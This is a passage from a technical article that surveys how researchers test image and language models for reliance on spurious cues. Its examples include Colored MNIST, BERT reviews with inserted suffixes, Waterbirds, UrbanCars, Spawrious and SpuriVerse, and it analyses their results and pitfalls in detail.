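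They tested at nine agreement rates from 10% to 90%, and at each rate they reported the best accuracy that any saved version of the model had reached. This can hide the problem, because the best version may differ from one rate to the next. If one version follows a colour rule and another follows the opposite rule, the best accuracy at each rate traces a V, with 90% at both ends and 50% in the middle, although neither version does well at both ends. When only the mix of agreeing and conflicting examples changes, a single model's accuracy follows a straight line, so it can't produce a V. If a published curve bends sharply upwards at both ends, the points probably come from different models.

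As a control, Xie and colleagues also raised the label noise from 25% to 50%. At 50% the digit's shape carries no information about the label, so any accuracy above chance has to come from colour. Their deliberately bad scheme did about equally well at both noise levels, which means it had ignored the digits. IRM and two methods that penalise differences in error between environments did better when the digits were informative.

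Accuracy that stays level as the correlation changes is better evidence that a model ignores the cue. Krueger and colleagues plotted accuracy against how strongly colour was linked to label for V-REx, a method that penalises the variance of errors across training environments. The line became flatter as they increased the penalty, but the training error rose. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) compares methods at agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 10%. Most did worse as the test moved away from the training environments, while the paper's own method stayed almost level.

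The height of the accuracy line matters too, since random guessing gives a flat line at 50%. Salaudeen and Koyejo trained on two of the three Colored MNIST environments at a time and tested on the third. Ordinary training scored 72%, 73% and 10% on the three held-out environments. The steadier of the two versions of their method scored 55%, 56% and 51%, so it avoided the drop to 10% but learned little about the digits.

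Flat accuracy can also hide reliance that affects only the model's confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and works out the best predictors exactly. Predictions run from −1 to +1, and the sign gives the decision. In the original task, the predictor that does best in training outputs 0.89 when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it outputs 0.31 in favour of the colour, so shape affects its confidence but never its decision. After the reversal, it is wrong 90% of the time.

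They then made shape the stronger signal, with 10% label noise and training agreement rates of 80% and 75%. The best predictor follows shape in every decision, so its accuracy is 90% at any agreement rate, but it is still more confident when the colour agrees. Its loss, half the average squared distance between prediction and label, rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28 when p is 10%, while a predictor that uses only shape stays at 0.18. A restricted form of IRM, which the practical IRMv1 approximates, did worse than ordinary training, with a loss of 0.38. A tester who cares about a model's confidence, such as a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, should therefore plot the loss as well as the accuracy.

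### When something else changes along with the mix

The opposite error is also possible, because a line can slope even when the model ignores the cue. In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) built a version of Colored MNIST in which they made some digits harder than others by flipping the labels of 0, 1, 5 and 6 with 5% probability and those of the other digits with 25% probability. They put 65% of the easy digits into the first training environment, 5% into the second and 30% into the test set.

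If all ten digits are about equally common, easy digits make up roughly 78% of the first environment, 6% of the second and 36% of the test. A perfect shape rule would then score about 91%, 76% and 82%. Its accuracy falls by about 8 points between the first environment and the reversed test, for reasons unrelated to colour. A tester can avoid attributing this drop to colour by keeping the mix of digits the same in every environment, or by scoring each digit separately.

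Training methods can make the same mistake. V-REx favours models whose errors are equal across environments, and the shape rule's errors here are not. Wong and colleagues calculated that the penalty for an idealised shape predictor is almost three times that for an idealised colour predictor. In their experiments, the uneven spread of digits lowered V-REx's accuracy on the reversed test from 67% to 58%. Their own method first reweights the examples so that the core features have the same distribution in both environments, then compares errors. Its accuracy stayed at about 75%.

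Krueger and colleagues created similar complications by varying the balance of the classes, of particular digits, or of two shades of each colour. V-REx outperformed IRM in all three cases, so neither method is reliably better when the inputs change in more than one way.

### When settings in between add information

When the model is fixed, there is a single two-valued cue, and only the mix changes, testing at p = 70% or 30% just checks that the points lie on a line. Intermediate settings do matter in three common situations.

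The most important is a model that uses several cues together. Imagine one that is right 90% of the time unless two independent cues both point to the wrong label, when its accuracy drops to 20%. If both cues have agreement rate p, then

accuracy = 90 − 70 × (1 − p)²

Accuracy is 89.3% at p = 0.9, 72.5% at p = 0.5 and 33.3% at p = 0.1. A line through the two outer points would predict 61.3% at p = 0.5, about 11 points too low. Testing one cue at a time would largely miss the problem, because accuracy is still 83.7% when the tester reverses one cue to 10% and leaves the other at 90%. With two cues, the tester needs the accuracy for all four combinations of aligned and conflicting cues.

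Continuous cues can also produce curves. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's example, e sets the strength of the cue. For the rule learned at e = 2, the average squared error at any value of e is

error = (0.8 − 0.4e)² + (1 − 0.4e)² + 0.16

The error has already risen to 1.8 when e reaches 0. The rule that uses only the core feature always has an error of 1, so it becomes the better of the two once e falls below about 0.65. The cue still points in the right direction there, so weakening the correlation is enough to make the shortcut harmful. Testing only the reversed environment would show that the shortcut fails, but not how little the correlation has to weaken before it does.

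Finally, the tester may vary the correlation in training instead of in the test. Each setting then produces a new model with its own A and C, so the results don't have to lie on a line. In the idealised version of Colored MNIST, the best predictor switches abruptly from shape to colour when the pooled training rate passes 75%.

### Changing the correlation in training

Salaudeen and Koyejo tried this by adding a third training environment to Colored MNIST. They label environments with a sign and a percentage, so "+70%" means an agreement rate of 70% and "−80%" means one of 20%. These are the accuracies on the reversed test, where p is 10%:

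| Method | Trained on 90% and 80% | With 70% added | With 20% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.5% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| Group DRO | 26.0% | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| IRM | 51.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| V-REx | 49.7% | 19.5% | 59.4% |

Group DRO concentrates on whichever training environment has the highest error. All the models were tuned on held-out data from the reversed environment, so their scores are optimistic. Each score comes from only three runs.

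The arithmetic explains most of the pattern for ordinary training. With equally large environments, adding the 70% environment lowers the pooled agreement rate from 85% to 80%, which is still above the crossing point, so colour remains the best rule. Adding the 20% environment lowers the pooled rate to 63%, so shape becomes the best rule. Ordinary training improved greatly but stayed far below the 75% that shape allows, probably because, as *Invariant and Transportable Representations* points out, networks learn colour much more easily than shape. Group DRO came close to 75% because it concentrates on the worst environment, and a colour rule gets 80% of the added environment wrong.

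The reversed test stayed the same throughout, but it differed much less from the training data once that data included an environment where colour usually indicated the wrong label. A score on a reversed test is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the range of agreement rates in training.

Wong and colleagues varied the training correlation more gradually, in a simulation with ten core features, ten spurious features and five classes. In each environment, the spurious features of a class scatter around a randomly drawn average. The team picked a random direction for each class and flipped these averages where necessary, so that they pointed towards that direction in all four training environments and away from it in the test. The parity angle controls how closely the averages align with this direction. At 90° the team made no further change, and at smaller angles it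 rotated the averages closer to the chosen direction. The spurious correlation is reversed in the test at every angle, but a smaller angle makes it more consistent across the training environments, so the spurious features are harder to tell apart from core features.

As the angle decreased from 90° to 70°, the accuracy of ordinary training on the reversed test fell from 44.8% to 30.5%. The accuracy of Wong and colleagues' method fell from 46.9% to 30.9%, so its lead shrank from 2.1 percentage points to 0.4. At 70° the cue varied less between the training environments, so methods that compare those environments had less variation to use.

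## Inserting spurious cues into real text and images

In a *semi-synthetic* environment, the tester keeps real inputs and their real labels and adds only the cue. For example, Grunenwald and colleagues put "moon" and "sun" into book reviews. The tester doesn't have to write equations for what makes a review negative or a bird a gull, because the real data already contain those relationships. But the tester usually has no oracle to compare the model with.

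The construction has four steps:

1. Take a labelled dataset and choose a cue with one version for each label, ideally one that means nothing for the task.
2. Choose a training agreement rate, such as 90%. With that probability, give each training example the version that matches its label, and otherwise give it the other version.
3. Train the model.
4. Insert the cue into held-out examples at several agreement rates and score the model at each.

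If the tester uses the same held-out examples at every rate, only the cue changes. The mix of easy and hard examples, which misled V-REx on the coloured digits, stays the same.

The cue matters only if the training rate is high enough. Müller and Berens found that, on a set of altered handwritten digits, methods for avoiding shortcuts did little better than ordinary training until the rate rose above 85%.

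### Suffixes on "the" and "and"

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, built two benchmarks of this kind from Amazon and Yelp reviews. They fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

In the first benchmark, which follows an earlier experiment by Veitch and colleagues, the cue is a meaningless suffix on the words "the" and "and". These words carry very little meaning, so changing them should leave the sentiment of a review alone. The team ran the benchmark separately on each site's reviews:

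1. They kept only reviews in which the two words appear early, at least twice in the first 30 words for Amazon and at least once for Yelp, where the words are less common.
2. They sampled 5,000 reviews per class for training, a fifth of which they set aside for choosing the best version of each model, and 2,000 per class for testing.
3. In 90% of the negative training reviews they added "xxxx" to the two words, so that "the" became "thexxxx", and in the other 10% they added "yyyy". For positive reviews they swapped the two suffixes.
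4. They made test sets with agreement rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%.
5. They repeated everything with five random seeds. Each seed gave a new training set, but the test reviews stayed the same.

They report F1, which combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of true positives that it finds. These are the average scores of ordinary fine-tuning on Yelp:

| Agreement rate in the test | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
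|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 92.9 | 81.9 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 49.2 |

A straight line fits all five F1 scores to within about 0.1 points. Extending it to agreement rates of 100% and 0% gives about 98 on aligned reviews and 44 on conflicting ones, so the nonsense suffix makes a difference of roughly 54 points. These figures are approximate because F1, unlike accuracy, is not an average over single examples.

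A model that used only the suffix would score 100 on aligned reviews and 0 on conflicting ones, so BERT was also using the text. It used the text much less when the team froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on top. That version's score fell from 86.4 to 26.9, which implies about 94 and 20 on the two groups.

More training data also helped. Yu and colleagues' method, causal fine-tuning, tries to separate the stable parts of BERT's representation of a text from the parts that change between environments. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning became insignificant as the training set approached 7,000 reviews per class. The cue is wrong 10% of the time, and the wording of a review, unlike shape on Colored MNIST, probably predicts the label better than the cue does. A model with enough examples would therefore gain by learning to use the wording.

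### The best method depends on the cue

The second benchmark mixes Amazon and Yelp reviews and inserts the platform tags "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" at the words "the" and "and". It imitates a company whose Amazon reviews are mostly positive when the company trains a model and mostly negative later. The sample sizes and agreement rates are the same as in the first benchmark.

The paper describes the rule confusingly. It has the tag matching the platform 90% of the time, but it also equates Yelp with label 1, and its printed example has "yelp.xxx" instead of "yelp.yyy". The scores suggest that the tag does follow the label. A version of the model using only low-level features scored 89.8 at 90% agreement and 12.6 at 10%, close to what a rule based on the tag alone would get. Anyone reusing the benchmark should check the released code.

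Yu and colleagues compared causal fine-tuning with two simple alternatives. Weight averaging takes the average of the model's weights at several points in training. WISE averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original BERT. The table gives F1 at 10% agreement:

| Cue | Ordinary | WISE | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, Yelp | 49.24 | 55.91 | 62.92 | 58.40 |
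| Suffix, Amazon | 49.33 | 50.40 | 59.75 | 56.40 |
| Suffix at 4 times the strength, Amazon | – | – | 41.15 | 42.42 |
| Suffix at 8 times the strength, Amazon | – | – | 33.05 | 33.11 |
| Platform tags | 37.78 | 31.83 | 47.41 | 49.22 |

With the original suffix, weight averaging beat causal fine-tuning by 3 to 5 points. With a stronger suffix, or with platform tags in its place, causal fine-tuning did better. WISE went from better than ordinary fine-tuning to worse. A paper's recommendation would therefore have depended on which of these cues it reported.

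Yu and colleagues conclude that their method, causal fine-tuning, is better suited to severe shifts, but the evidence is weak. Its lead was 1.3 points at four times the strength and almost zero at eight. With the platform tags, their significance tests found no difference between causal fine-tuning and weight averaging at agreement rates of 70% and 50%. They skipped the tests at 30% and 10% because the margins looked very large, but the margin over weight averaging was only 1.1 and 1.8 points. It is safer to conclude that weight averaging lost its lead than that causal fine-tuning overtook it.

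A cue can be strong because it predicts the label well or because it is conspicuous. The stronger suffixes were more conspicuous but no more predictive, since the agreement rate in training stayed at 90%. Even so, the score of causal fine-tuning at 10% agreement fell from 56 to 33.

In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of cue size using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In each of five classes, 99.5% of the training images had the class's usual colour. The team varied only the size of the coloured patch. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch, 66% with a medium one and 97% with a small one. A tester can therefore get almost any result by changing the size of the cue, so a published score means little unless the cue's size is reported too.

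Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, say that the difficulty of such a test depends on how often the cue goes with the label, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the real task. They combine these in one number, K, which measures how much better a model predicts the test group it does worst on when its training gives rare groups more weight. K rose when they made the backgrounds in the Waterbirds photographs match the labels more often, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

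They also found that benchmarks can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. In published results, the method that ranked best on Waterbirds ranked second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, so a spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty in NICO++, and there is little reason to expect the two rankings to agree.

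The same unevenness appears in newer language models. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues inserted irrelevant words, dates and other patterns into either 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, with two methods that train it to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

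On questions about a passage where the cue was an inserted word or date, supervised fine-tuning often scored 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for the other two methods. The other two did better on arithmetic problems. Raising the share of affected examples to 90% hurt some combinations badly but left others unchanged or slightly improved.

### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known image benchmark with an inserted cue is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs from a collection that includes an exact outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds.

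In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set this way because they made the images themselves, and it gives them enough examples of the rare combinations to score each group reliably.

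An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by each group's share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy varied widely with training settings. It dropped to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% with only one pass through the training data, though average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Joshi and colleagues later got worst-group accuracies between 65.7% and 80.1% with ordinary training, depending on choices such as early stopping and adding altered copies of the images. A new method that reaches 80% may therefore have beaten only a poorly tuned baseline.

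All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When Joshi and colleagues started from random weights instead, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 10% to 24%. Training on equal numbers of all four groups raised it to only about 51%, no better than guessing. Waterbirds contains too few birds for a network to learn from scratch what a waterbird looks like, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a network uses what it learned about birds in pretraining.

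### Several cues at once

Real images usually contain more than one possible shortcut. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car in the middle, a scene behind it and another object to its right. The model classifies the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to a fire hydrant or stop sign, and country cars on forest or field roads, next to an animal such as a cow or horse.

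The background and the object each agree with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025) reports that, of the 4,000 training images for each label, both cues agree with the label in 3,610, only the background conflicts with it in 190, only the object conflicts with it in 190, and both conflict with it in 10. All combinations are equally common in the test set.

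With ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.6%, again weighted to match the training mix. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background conflicted and 11.2 points lower when only the object did. When both conflicted, it was 69.2 points lower, compared with the 26.5 points expected if the two effects added up. Much as in the earlier example, most of the drop came from the two conflicts occurring together.

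Li and colleagues then tested methods that use cue labels, giving them labels for only one of the two cues. The methods mostly corrected for the labelled cue but did worse on the other. For example, group DRO with background labels cut the background gap to 4.2 points but increased the object gap from about 11 points to 26.9. With object labels, it cut the object gap to 0.5 points but increased the background gap from about 15 points to 31.4. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

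The accuracies for all four combinations make the results clearer. They can be calculated from the published gaps and, for images with both cues aligned, from the weighted averages. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy when the background conflicts, weighting aligned and conflicting objects equally.

| Training | Both aligned | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict | Loss from a conflicting background |
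|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 82% | 86% | 28% | 37 points |
| Domain-independent, object labels | 96% | 58% | 97% | 58% | 38 points |
| Group DRO, object labels | 98% | 64% | 95% | 41% | 44 points |
| Subsampling, object labels | 96% | 33% | 96% | 31% | 64 points |

Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue. It made the model ignore the object almost completely. With a misleading background, accuracy fell from 82% to 58% when the object was aligned and rose from 28% to 58% when the object was also misleading. On average, the background mattered about as much as before.

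Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, has an explanation for this pattern, which he calls the loss of accidental support. In his simplified model, each feature has a fixed strength, and the model classifies an example correctly if

core feature + aligned cues − conflicting cues > 0

Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. If only the background conflicts, the total is 2 + 2.5 − 3 = 1.5, and the answer is correct. If the developer then trains the model to ignore the object, the total falls to −1 and the answer is wrong, even though the background's strength hasn't changed. When both cues conflict, the same training raises the total from −3.5 to −1. In this additive model, suppressing a spurious cue never makes the worst group worse, but it can make other groups worse.

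This can't be the whole explanation for UrbanCars, because subsampling raised the loss caused by a conflicting background from 37 points to 64. Subsampling discards images until all the groups are the same size, which here leaves about 800 of the original 8,000. With so few images, the network probably learned less about cars and really did rely more on the background.

Alavi checked the explanation on real photographs by adding a second cue, a semi-transparent watermark, to a version of Waterbirds. He suppressed a cue by editing every training image so that the cue no longer predicted the label. On images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, suppressing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. On images where only the background conflicted, suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when he suppressed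 the background, to 85.8% when he suppressed the watermark, and to 98.2% when he suppressed both.

A test can also miss redundant cues. Alavi added eight cues to photographs of cats and dogs and randomised them one at a time. The model's answer rarely changed, because the other seven cues still indicated the same answer, and in three of five runs this test found no cues. Measuring the change in the model's confidence, rather than in its answer, revealed all eight.

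Adding a second spurious cue can reduce the overall damage. *MiMu* (2025) compared image classifiers trained with a background cue, a watermark cue or both. The background cue alone did the most damage and the watermark alone did much less. The model trained with both fell in between, apparently because the watermark reduced its reliance on the background.

### Are inserted cues too artificial?

Real restaurant reviews don't contain "thexxxx", and a spelling checker would remove it. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar objection to the image benchmarks Waterbirds and UrbanCars, arguing that their cues are unrealistically easy to learn. They built an alternative, SpuCoAnimals, from unedited ImageNet photographs. Waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land, as in the Waterbirds benchmark, while small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. Ordinary training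 achieved a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, and the best method they tried reached only 49.1%.

Several methods had exceeded 90% on Waterbirds, where the cue is inserted, but their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while those for SpuCoAnimals started from random weights. Without pretraining, the best methods reached only about 52% on Waterbirds. Much of the difference between the two datasets may therefore come from pretraining rather than from whether the cue is inserted or natural.

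Yu and colleagues defend inserted cues by arguing that they isolate one mechanism, whereas the factors that link a cue to a label in deployment are usually unobserved. A tester can also repeat the test exactly, at any agreement rate and with any number of seeds. They add that they edited the text directly instead of generating it from the causal model behind their method, so the benchmark does not simply reproduce the method's assumptions.

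This defence is convincing when a model fails the test. The suffix had no meaning, so the 54-point difference between aligned and conflicting reviews is clear evidence that BERT will use a worthless cue if doing so helps in training. A good score is harder to interpret, because a training method that stops a model from using odd strings of letters may not stop it from using a subtle cue, such as the writing style of customers on one platform. The defence also leaves open how conspicuous the cue should be, although that choice changed the ranking of methods in Yu and colleagues' own experiments.

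Researchers can make an inserted cue more realistic by copying one that models have already picked up from natural data. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of the validation images of cartons do. The watermarked images probably come from the websites of carton factories. The team put a similar watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated several times, on every validation image.

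Adding a watermark to the test images cut a standard network's accuracy across all 1,000 classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. Accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points, as expected if the models treated the watermark as a sign of a carton. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, lost only 4 to 5 points in most versions, but it too became better at recognising cartons. The models had learned the watermark cue from ordinary photographs.

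A tester can also leave the text as it is and choose which examples to keep. *Inoculation Prompting (2025)* fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers filtered the training data so that every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, then reversed the correlation in the test data. Although the cue already occurred in the reviews, they added tags naming the concept to the prompts because this made the correlation easier to learn. In a second experiment, with mentions of food as the cue, they left the tags out to make the correlation less obvious.

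## Generating test inputs for pretrained models

A tester who needs photographs of bulldogs in the snow can now ask a generative model for them. Text-to-image models draw pictures from a written description, and language models write or rewrite text. Both can produce combinations of label and cue that are rare in existing data, and the cue can be something that really occurs in photographs or prose, unlike a nonsense suffix. The usual procedure has four steps:

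1. Write a description, or prompt, for every combination of label and cue, and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day.
2. Generate many examples from each prompt.
3. Discard the examples that don't match their prompt.
4. Draw from what is left to assemble training and test sets with the correlations the test needs.

Only the last step sets the correlation, so one collection of examples can supply any agreement rate.

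### Dogs on generated backgrounds

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to make 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six types of location. The prompt template had slots for breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day. The last three gave 72 versions of each pairing of breed and location. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generated the images but sometimes left out the dog, so the team ran a captioning model over the results and kept only the images whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog".

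Lynch and colleagues assembled the images in two ways. In the *one-to-one* sets, each breed has its own background, which appears in 97% of the breed's images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single neutral background. In the test set, every breed appears on a background it never had in training, and in all but one case that background belonged to another breed. In the *many-to-many* sets, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds in training, and the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test set. They compare this swap to two groups of animals that migrate in winter into each other's territory.

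| Breed | One-to-one (hard), main training background | Test | Many-to-many (easy), training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |

The background predicts the breed better in the one-to-one sets than in the many-to-many sets. In the one-to-one sets, a rule that uses only the background gets about 94% of the training images right, because it has to guess only on the neutral background. In the many-to-many sets, the same rule gets only 50% right, because a background such as dirt only narrows the choice to a bulldog or a dachshund. A model can still use the background to pick the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them. This strategy gets every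 training image right, because none shows a bulldog or dachshund on the other pair's backgrounds, but it gets every test image wrong.

These are the test accuracies, in per cent, of ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet:

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
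| Group DRO | 80.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 60.9 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 63.2 | 68.9 |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 54.4 |

CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE all penalise differences in how the network's internal features are distributed across environments. Every method scored 98% to 99% on in-distribution data, so an ordinary held-out test could not have separated them. Models trained the ordinary way lost 15 to 45 points on the shifted tests, and their mistakes followed the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one set, their most common mistake was labelling dachshunds as labradors, and the test dachshunds stood in snow, as the labradors had in training.

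The ranking of the methods is less dependable than the drop in accuracy. With the smaller ResNet-18, MMD-AAE had the best average of the six methods, at 71.9%. With ResNet-50 it averaged 70.2%, level with ordinary training. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by testing how well ordinary training did on different combinations, and they offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. ResNet-50 with ordinary training did worse on the medium many-to-many set than on the hard one.

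### When the tester cannot see the training data

Lynch and colleagues could set the training correlation because they trained the models. Most people who test a large vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, can't do this because the developer has already trained it on a vast collection of images and text that outsiders usually can't inspect. Testers therefore don't know which cues went with which labels, or how often, and have to infer this from how the model behaves.

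*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) guesses the cues by having a language model propose things that tend to appear with an object. It then uses an object detector to sort photographs by whether they contain the object and the cue. The most useful photographs contain the cue but not the object, because if the tested model reports the object there, it is probably relying on the cue. The paper also removes objects from photographs, in one variant filling the hole with generated background, and can then ask the model whether the object is still there.

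A tester with access to a model's internals can search more widely. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from a list of 20,000 common English words plus specialist terms. A separate model scores how strongly each word applies to each of a few hundred images. The method then finds the direction in the tested model's internal activations that corresponds to each word, and calculates how moving the activations in that direction would change the model's answer.

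The method was tested on synthetic images, where the true direction of a cue's effect was known. OpenFlamingo-4B was fine-tuned on data in which a cue had a correlation of −0.8 with the label, then probed with images in which the correlation was positive. The method found the true direction of the cue's effect in 92% of 60 trials. A simpler method, which looks only at which features correlate with the model's answers, did so in 18%, because it picked up the correlation in the probe images instead of the one the model had learned. The new method failed on positional cues, such as left and right, and it can't examine models available only through an API.

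### Working backwards from a model's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, need no internal access and no list of suspected cues. They begin with questions that a strong model gets wrong, and look for the cue that misled it:

1. **Collect errors.** They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
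2. **Propose a cue.** They asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation could explain each error and, if so, which features were responsible. This left 1,717 errors.
3. **Have people check it.** Human annotators reviewed the explanations, corrected some of the cues and accepted 194.
4. **Generate images with and without the cue.** GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions for each question, both with the same correct answer but only one with the cue. If an umbrella had led the model to call a sunny day rainy, both scenes would be sunny and one would contain an umbrella. Stable Diffusion drew ten images from each description. The annotators checked the images and rewrote descriptions that had produced unfaithful ones.
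5. **Compare accuracy.** GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 images. The team kept a cue if at least one of these models scored at least 30 percentage points higher without it.

The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 cues. Each comes with the original photograph and the ten generated images that contain the cue, for 1,364 questions in all. About 33% of the cues involve objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles that make a walker look like a skier. Another 37% involve an object so prominent that the model overlooks the one in the question. A few of the rest are hard to call correlations, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

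The 30-point rule is fairly lenient, because with ten images it amounts to a difference of three. If a cue had no effect and a model got each image right half the time, the cue would still pass by luck about 13% of the time. With three such models tested independently, it would pass for at least one of them about a third of the time. Of the 194 candidates, 124 (64%) passed, so most of those cues are probably real, but some may not be.

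Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. The last column below gives accuracy on questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
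| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs, as expected if the cue points to a wrong answer. GPT-4o's 17.3% is not comparable with the other models' results, because the team chose photographs that had fooled GPT-4o.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to the cues, but the two columns use different questions, and the random questions come with real photographs instead of generated ones. The generated images without the cue would be a much better comparison, since they share the question and the generator with the cued images. The team used them to select the cues but left them out of this table.

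SpuriVerse itself also contains a cue, because the correct answer is option B in more than 60% of its questions (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*). A program that always chose B would therefore beat all 15 models. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama 3.2 11B scored 39.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5%, whereas Qwen had been well ahead of Llama on the generated images in the original order. The two teams' set-ups may also have differed in other ways.

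This complicates the most hopeful result in the original paper. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated images for some of the cues and tested them on photographs involving other cues. Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% and Llama's from 41.6% to 80.0%. The team took this as a sign that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, but a model that had learned to favour option B would also have improved. Both models got worse on the random questions, Qwen by 14 points and Llama by 17, which fits either explanation.

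The team also told GPT-4o that an image might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them before answering. This raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16% to 42% and lowered its accuracy on random questions by only 2 points. Asking it only to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the photographs to 25%. GPT-4o could evidently identify the right answer in many of the images it had got wrong.

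All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published SpuriVerse scores for the leading models of late 2026. The limited evidence suggests that the problem persists in newer vision-language models, at least the smaller open ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* (August 2026) still found errors driven by backgrounds in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that newer models can be markedly more susceptible than older ones, even when they score higher on general benchmarks, and suggests that larger training sets are the reason. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) says that identifying the correlations a model has learned is an unsolved problem, because nobody knows in advance what to look for.

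### Sentence structure as a cue

In text, the cue can be as abstract as grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models learn to associate a sentence structure with a subject area. A structure here is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

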